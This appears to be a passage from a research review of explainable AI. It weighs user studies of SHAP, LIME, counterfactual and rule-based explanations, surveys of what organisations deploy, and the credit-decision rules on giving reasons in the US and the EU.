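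Common sources of bias were unclear random assignment and the exclusion of participants after assignment. Studies at high risk of bias reported gains more than five times as large as those in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero.

This small average combines quite different results. Five unusual results account for most of the variation between studies, and removing them leaves the average at 0.10. Haag concludes that the effect is inconsistent and seems to depend on the task and on how the explanation is presented, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

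The differences between types of explanation were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.49), but the types may still differ, because the interval for counterfactuals includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm. Haag also counts anchors, which are rules, as counterfactuals. The analysis therefore can't support separate usability grades for rule extraction and counterfactuals. It also excludes experiments in which people predict the model's output, so its results apply only to decisions.

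### One loan task, four kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, compared several families of explanation on the same task. They recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Most of the 288 knew little about lending. Each person practised on eight loan applications with feedback, then accepted or rejected eight more, earning a bonus of £0.12 for each correct decision.

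One group had no AI. Another saw a random forest's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy (83%). The other four groups each also saw one type of explanation: three similar past applications, a chart of SHAP values, a rule from Anchors, or three counterfactuals from DiCE.

No explanation passed the study's main test of accuracy, which required a *p*-value below 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest, at 0.015, followed by SHAP at 0.035. The six groups did not differ significantly in direct comparisons.

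Cau and Spano nevertheless conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy, based partly on an analysis they ran after the main test. They report that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct advice but tended to reduce accuracy when the advice was correct. These findings cannot both be true, because following correct advice means making the correct decision.

These figures are probably interaction terms, which measure how an effect differs between loans with correct and incorrect advice. If so, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, multiplying the odds by about 2.4, and by 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. Helping people mainly when the AI is wrong would be very useful, but a new experiment would have to confirm this pattern.

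The results for individual loans show that people can misjudge when to rely on AI advice. Participants agreed with the AI on 77% of the loans where it was wrong, compared with 69% of those where it was right. The AI was right on five of the eight loans, so always following it would have scored 62.5%. Participants with AI advice averaged about 52%.

The AI's displayed confidence was part of the problem, because it was high on two of the three loans the AI got wrong and low on three of the five it got right. Participants followed the high-confidence predictions much more often, and none of the explanations clearly corrected this.

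Other experiments in Haag's review found problems with how people relied on AI. When Bauer and colleagues showed people LIME attributions for borrowers, some relied too much on incorrect predictions and made worse decisions. Carton and colleagues found that highlighting the words behind a prediction led people to miss more toxic comments. In contrast, Buçinca and colleagues found that pictures of similar meals helped people notice when an AI had misjudged a meal's fat content.

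### Rules or weights?

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested how well 340 people could predict the answers of a small neural network. The network used six features to judge either the quality of wines or whether mushrooms were edible. Participants learned about the network from a surrogate tree, a set of linear weights, or a mixture of the two.

Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in view and some from memory. In another 40 trials, they tried to change the network's answer by altering one feature. The researchers chose cases in which the surrogates agreed with the network 90% of the time, so neither had an advantage in fidelity. The table shows the main differences between the tree and the weights.

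| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the mushroom network, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the wine network, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the wine network's answer | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the prediction tasks, and applying either explanation perfectly would give 90%. Even in the best of these results, people made more than twice as many errors as the surrogate.

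Neither format was better overall. The tree suited the mushroom data, whose patterns were less linear, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. The weights were easier to remember. On both datasets, people who used the tree did much worse once it was out of view, while those who used the weights did about as well from memory.

Participants using the tree did poorly at changing the wine network's answer, which illustrates a weakness of surrogates. The tree's thresholds show where its own answer changes, which may not be where the network's changes, so a participant could cross a threshold as shown without changing the network's answer.

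Earlier comparisons also disagree. Rawshan and colleagues cite one experiment in which rules helped people predict a model's behavior with less effort, another in which LIME worked better than rules, and a large study in which people found decision trees easier to interpret than logistic regression. Usability depends on the task and the data, so a fixed score for rules or for weights would hide these differences.

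### Do simpler models help?

Rawshan and colleagues found that making a model smaller did not significantly change how well people understood it. They gave some participants a tree of depth two and others a tree of depth three, and likewise compared three weights with six.

That range is narrow, since even a tree of depth three has at most eight leaves. The result doesn't show that people could cope equally well with the hundreds or thousands of rules that some extraction methods produce. The trees and weights were also surrogates for the network that made the decisions.

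Interpretable architectures rarely appear in these experiments, so Haag could not compare them with post-hoc methods. One exception in the review is an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who asked participants whether a change to a piece of furniture, such as making it longer, would raise or lower its price. LIME explanations improved participants' answers compared with no support, but SHAP values and explanations from an additive model did not.

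Chen and colleagues suggest that people found LIME easier to learn. The question may also have favoured LIME, because its slope shows directly whether more length raises the price. A SHAP value shows how an item's length contributes to its price relative to a baseline. An additive model's full curve would also show the slope, but the contribution it gives for a single item would not. A readable model may therefore need the right display to help people. The experiment didn't test whether people could spot a readable model's errors.

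### Ranges instead of single counterfactuals

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature instead of one changed version of the input. For the toy lender, it might show that an applicant with two debts would succeed with any income from £56,000 to £70,000.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two formats in an online experiment with 236 people. Participants estimated house prices after seeing each house's features and an AI's prediction. Depending on their group, they also saw no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual.

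Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. On the study's scale, intervals reduced the error by 0.164 (*p* < 0.05), single counterfactuals by 0.123 (*p* = 0.079) and importance scores by 0.097 (*p* = 0.163). The study found no significant differences between the types of explanation, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior. The estimates for intervals and single counterfactuals are close, so the fact that only intervals reached significance is weak evidence that they are better.

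The paper treats these smaller errors as a sign that people understood the model better. However, participants could see the AI's prediction while making their estimates, so the test measured how well they made decisions with the AI's help. In the next part of the experiment, they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction without seeing the prediction or an explanation. No group did significantly better than another at either task. Intervals may have helped people use a prediction they could see, but the experiment found no sign that people learned to predict what the AI would say.

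Finally, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate each price or do it themselves. The interval group chose the AI more often than the control group did. This was probably a good choice, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, because every group then chose the AI most of the time.

### Feeling that one understands

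People may not understand an explanation even when it matches the model perfectly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI whose true rule the researchers knew. The AI sorted line graphs into two classes according to short peaks or troughs. Participants saw each graph with a highlighted region, as in a feature attribution, and predicted the class. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

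The researchers varied how much of the highlighted region overlapped with the part of the graph that mattered.

| Correct overlap | Predictions right | People who described the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell clearly when correctness dropped from 100% to 70%, but hardly changed between 70% and 55%, when most people were already close to guessing. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so the experiment can't show whether small improvements in correctness matter to people.

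Even fully correct explanations helped only some participants. Of the people who received them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, while many others remained near chance. Nine of those 23 described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, so a test of prediction can overstate how well people could explain the AI to a customer or a court.

People's confidence in their understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group whose explanations were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although the group barely did better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the explanations were fully correct, but in most other cases they barely correlated at all. Satisfaction surveys are therefore least informative when an explanation is faulty.

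The loan study found the opposite mismatch. Participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts, but counterfactuals came closer to improving accuracy.

### Which counterfactual would people choose?

Most counterfactual searches minimise distance, on the assumption that a smaller change is easier to make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a pilot with 20 crowd workers. Each worker saw 20 rejected loan applications and chose the more acceptable of two possible changes to each. They chose the mathematically closer change in 63.81% of cases.

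Random guessing would give 50%, so distance predicted people's choices only modestly well. The researchers included only pairs in which ordinary distance and a weighted distance favoured different options, so the figure doesn't show how often people prefer the closest counterfactual in general. The weighted distance, which used the researchers' own estimates of how hard each feature is to change, did worse, matching about 36% of choices.

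Participants disagreed about what was difficult. One would rather have moved from a private employer to the government than borrow less, which was the opposite of what the researchers had assumed. The team therefore ran a second study with 41 people and estimated a separate set of weights for each person from 25 choices. The weighted distance is

Σ *w*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′| / rangeᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is how hard the person finds it to change feature *i*.

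For the toy applicant, suppose incomes have a range of £100,000 and the number of debts has a range of five. Earning £26,000 more then has an unweighted distance of 0.26, and clearing two debts has a distance of 0.40. For someone who finds raising their income three times as hard as clearing debts, the income distance triples to 0.78, which makes clearing the debts the easier option.

In 80.2% of choices in a later session, participants preferred the option that ranked higher under their own weights to the one with the smaller ordinary distance. One participant also considered an income rise of more than 20% unrealistic without a new job, and another would not aim for a credit score above 780.

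Choudhury and colleagues combined the weights and limits into a model that predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%). With so few choices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%, and the team tested the model on the same study that had inspired it. The participants were also stating preferences about imaginary loans, and nobody had to earn more money or clear a debt, so the study doesn't show which advice people would manage to follow.

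### How few methods face a test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 matched their search terms for human evaluation. They removed 16 that were off topic, read the rest, and found that 128 (0.7% of all the explainable AI papers) included a study with people.

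The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and required "human" or "user" to appear just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Those words did not include "study", so the search would miss many papers that describe a "user study". The abstracts by Rawshan and colleagues and Baer and colleagues both use that phrase and none of the required ones, so the search would miss their two experiments, which had 540 participants in total.

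The total also includes papers that may not need a user study, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries that specialists can check directly. Figures are higher in narrower samples, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found 11% at three leading conferences. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. They point out that even if their own count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a test with people.

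Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others simply asked participants whether something was explainable or compared a new method with an obviously flawed alternative.

### Can crowd workers stand in for experts?

Whether explanations help depends on who uses them. Loan applicants are members of the public, so crowd workers are reasonable participants for a study of recourse, even though no real loan is at stake. They are a poorer substitute for loan officers or doctors, who have information about a case that the model lacks. For this reason, Cau and Spano warn against applying their results to experts.

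Expertise can change the effect of an explanation. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment on identifying birds in which incorrect explanations harmed non-experts more than experts, presumably because experts could recognise some of the errors. Their own study used abstract graphs so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. This isolates the effect of the explanation, but a cardiologist reading a heart signal would usually have prior knowledge to draw on.

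But experts don't always benefit more. Gombolay and colleagues, whose work Haag includes, ran two studies on diagnosing neurological disorders, one with the general public and one with medical participants. Explanations did not consistently improve accuracy, and more experienced participants seemed to make worse decisions. Experts' opinions of an explanation also can't replace testing it. Suh and colleagues cite work in which specialists greatly overestimated how well they understood methods they had helped to design.

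Even among crowd workers, the participants can be a selective group. Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 people and excluded 300 who failed questions about how to read the explanations. Their accuracy figures come only from people who had already shown they could read them. A lender that sent the same explanations to all its customers should expect worse results.

Artificial tasks can also change what counts as good reliance. In the loan study, the AI's stated accuracy was 83%, but the researchers deliberately chose loans on which it was right only 62.5% of the time. This made it easier to study errors, but it penalised people for trusting the stated figure. The same trust would have served them better with a real system that matched its stated accuracy.

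Researchers usually can't recruit enough experts for a single study to detect a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Haag's average of 0.09, a simple two-group experiment needs about 1,900 people per group. With 25 doctors per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or larger, which is more than the average benefit of having AI advice at all. Researchers can recruit enough crowd workers to test whether people can read an explanation format and use it to predict a model's output. But testing whether the format improves expert decisions would usually require several hospitals or banks to run the same experiment and pool their results.

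## What do organisations use in practice, and why?

Organisations mostly use feature attributions, especially SHAP, and show them mainly to their own staff. People who are refused credit usually get something simpler, such as a short list of reasons. The two practices have different histories, and law is the main influence only on what applicants are told.

### What engineers and analysts use

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. About thirty interviewees discussed how their organisations used explanations. Feature attributions were by far the most common method, and Shapley values were the most common kind of attribution. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation, such as a surrogate tree or a rule set for a whole model.

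The paper lists eight selected uses:

| Model's task | Explanation | Who used it | How they judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Attribution | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance risk | Attribution | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Malicious reviews | Attribution | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Cash distribution | Attribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
| Smile detection | Attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
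| Sentiment of posts | Attribution | Engineers | Size of change |
| Medicare applications | Counterfactual | Engineers | Size of change |
| Objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Engineers | Size of change |

The third column lists no borrowers, patients or drivers, and none of the measures in the last column test whether anyone made better decisions. Shapley values satisfy completeness by construction, so passing a completeness test is not evidence that they helped a loan officer.

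One company in the study explains credit models for financial institutions. Before a launch, risk analysts use Shapley values to check that the model uses the features a person would use. The company found that LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition. Comparing explanations with intuition is a reasonable way to look for bugs, but it favours explanations that confirm what analysts already believe.

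Several organisations wanted to show explanations to the public but could not. An insurer hoped to tell customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and mostly picked out unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premium. Other obstacles were counterfactuals that described impossible changes and the risk that explanations would leak private data.

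The counterfactual project came closest to helping applicants. Its developers wanted to flag errors in applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and explain how to correct them. They replaced a slow search with a faster one and let experts rule out unrealistic changes. Engineers also used the average distance to a counterfactual to compare the robustness of models.

Another company built part of its system for detecting drowsy drivers to be readable. It trained separate networks to recognise signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then combined their outputs with a simple model, much like a concept bottleneck. Bhatt and colleagues describe the design but give no results for accuracy or road safety.

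### More recent surveys

SHAP and LIME are still popular. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts, of whom eight mentioned SHAP and seven mentioned LIME. They used these methods for tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching CVs to jobs. Only four of the 15 said their methods met their goals.

Finance shows a similar pattern. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used methods among UK financial firms (cited in Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025, *Managing explanations*).

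Interpretable architectures appear more common in a survey that asks about them directly. Of the 43 researchers and practitioners who responded to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 18 used interpretable models, and nine of those used no post-hoc methods. But only about a fifth of the 43 worked in industry, so the survey is a poor guide to what companies deploy.

Surveys of explanation methods can also miss readable models. A traditional credit scorecard is an additive model, so a lender that uses one may have no separate explanation method to report. Credit scoring was common enough by 1997 for a US bank regulator to issue examination guidance that stayed in place until April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). This long use shows that lenders can run their business on scoring models, but not that applicants understand them.

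### Turning a score into reasons for refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can derive these from a score in four steps:

1. Choose a reference, such as the average applicant or one who just passes.
2. Calculate how much each of the applicant's features lowers the score compared with the reference.
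3. Rank the features and keep the largest.
4. Put each one into words that the applicant can understand.

The first step can determine the answer. The toy lender's refused applicant earns £30,000, has two debts and scores −1.3. The last three references in this table score exactly zero, which is just enough to pass.

| Reference | Effect of income | Effect of debts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
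| Average applicant: £50,000, one debt | −1.0 | −0.8 | Income |
| £40,000, one debt | −0.5 | −0.8 | Debts |
| £56,000, two debts | −1.3 | 0 | Income |
| £24,000, no debts | +0.3 | −1.6 | Debts |

The lender's formula is fully readable, and every number in the table is correct. An interpretable architecture therefore removes doubt about the calculation, but the lender still has to choose and justify a reference.

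Additive models suit this duty best because each feature's effect is part of the model. SHAP can produce a similar list for a black box, but the lender also has to check any approximation and decide how to treat related features. A single counterfactual is less suitable because it can leave out a principal reason. For example, "You would have succeeded with an income of £56,000" doesn't mention debts. The extracted rule from earlier, "one or more debts and income under 40", includes both features but doesn't rank them.

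The wording of the reasons matters as much as their ranking. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) describes federal guidance on what a lender must say if it cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. No explanation method can supply those details if the model's input is only a general "shopping score".

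### The current US rules

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders not to rely on a sample checklist of reasons when the listed reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. In an earlier circular, quoted in the ABA Banking Journal (2022), the CFPB said that lenders could not excuse themselves because their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand."

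The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, in a notice covering 67 documents (Federal Register, 2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it would not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review. It criticised some of the documents for going beyond the law but did not single out either circular.

Lenders still have a legal duty to give reasons when they refuse credit. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results.

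The CFPB may also have issued new guidance in May. According to Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Circular 2026-03 makes lenders responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons even when their models are uninterpretable. Lenders should confirm the circular's status with the CFPB, because Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools and the description closely matches the withdrawn 2022 circular. The duty under Regulation B applies either way.

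A credit decision can be unfair even when the lender gives accurate reasons for it. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. A lender could correctly cite an applicant's rental history in a denial notice without revealing that its model uses that history as a proxy. An auditor would have to compare decisions across many applicants to find that out.

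From January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). An applicant whose file wrongly lists a second debt could spot the error in the data without a surrogate or a counterfactual, but the data would not show how much the error affected the decision.

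### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means for credit checks (case C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that the refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* summarises the ruling as requiring the company to explain the procedure and principles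 it actually applied, but not to disclose its algorithm.

The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the toy applicant, a lender might say that an income of £56,000 would have led to approval and £50,000 would not. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not ask for the smallest change or for one the person could make, so a lender can answer with a few model calls and no search.

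A counterfactual explanation can also help people contest a decision. An applicant who learns that a different age would have changed the result can't change their age, but may have grounds for a complaint. SHAP values alone would not be enough, because they don't show what the result would be at a different income. An applicant who wants advice for a future application would also need to know how long the counterfactual will hold, since retraining the model can invalidate it.

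Companies can't use trade secrecy to avoid the duty altogether. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then assesses the claim. The person may never see the formula, but the court or authority can check whether the explanation matches it.

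### What financial supervisors expect

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, giving their own views in a Bank for International Settlements paper, warn supervisors that post-hoc explanations can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. An explanation may not hold for a wider population, and there is no generally accepted way to tell whether it is correct. They suggest that counterfactuals may suit ordinary consumers better than technical explanations.

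Under 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, insurers could use only simple models, or use a complex model with a tool such as SHAP or LIME. Where the risks are high or the tools have limitations, they could consider a simpler model instead.

In one example based on that guidance, a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These shares are easy to read, but they don't show whether each factor raised or lowered the premium, or what a different car would cost to insure.

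Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let firms choose complex models over readable ones when the complex models perform better and the firms manage the risks. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, a regulator could set a minimum for the result, which would limit the damage from an error that nobody can explain.

US supervisors have become less prescriptive. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the guidance in place since 2011. It mentions "interpretability measures", alongside comparison with other models, as one practical way to assess a model whose theory is difficult to examine. Banks will not face criticism solely for not following the guidance, which excludes generative AI.

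The same overhaul withdrew a handbook that had told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk. But by November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving examiners a new framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS.

### Why popular methods may not be the most usable

Adoption depends on practical factors such as ease of deployment, as well as on the quality of the explanations. Bhatt and colleagues found that approximate Shapley methods were simple to deploy, whereas the counterfactual software available at the time often worked only with particular models or needed access to their internals.

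The order of work can also rule out an interpretable architecture. The credit company in their study lets data scientists train a model to the accuracy they want and adds Shapley values afterwards, by which point they have already chosen the model. A team that has learned to use SHAP can also reuse it on the next model, while a new interpretable model needs its own design and approval.

Time limits can rule out an otherwise suitable method. In the modelled fraud example, rule extraction was too slow for live transactions. Supplier secrecy can also limit the choice of method. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data. It may then be able to query the model with KernelSHAP or LIME, but not run TreeSHAP, which needs the trees themselves. About half of the firms in the 2024 UK survey said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from outside suppliers.

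Organisations also respond to legal and management pressure. A legal duty to list the principal reasons for a decision favours methods that rank features. SHAP and LIME are safer choices for compliance departments because some regulators name them as examples. Some of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees said that senior managers had promoted explainability, and that it was sometimes treated as a formality.

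Popularity is therefore weak evidence of usability, especially for people outside the organisation. Engineers may find SHAP useful for debugging even if applicants can't use it to contest a refusal. Widespread use doesn't show that specialists are satisfied either. In the 2025 interviews, at least four of the eight experts who mentioned SHAP did not say that their methods met their goals.

Lenders could collect better evidence by randomly giving refused applicants either a list of reasons alone or the same list with a counterfactual. They could then record how many in each group found an error in their data, appealed successfully or qualified for a later loan.
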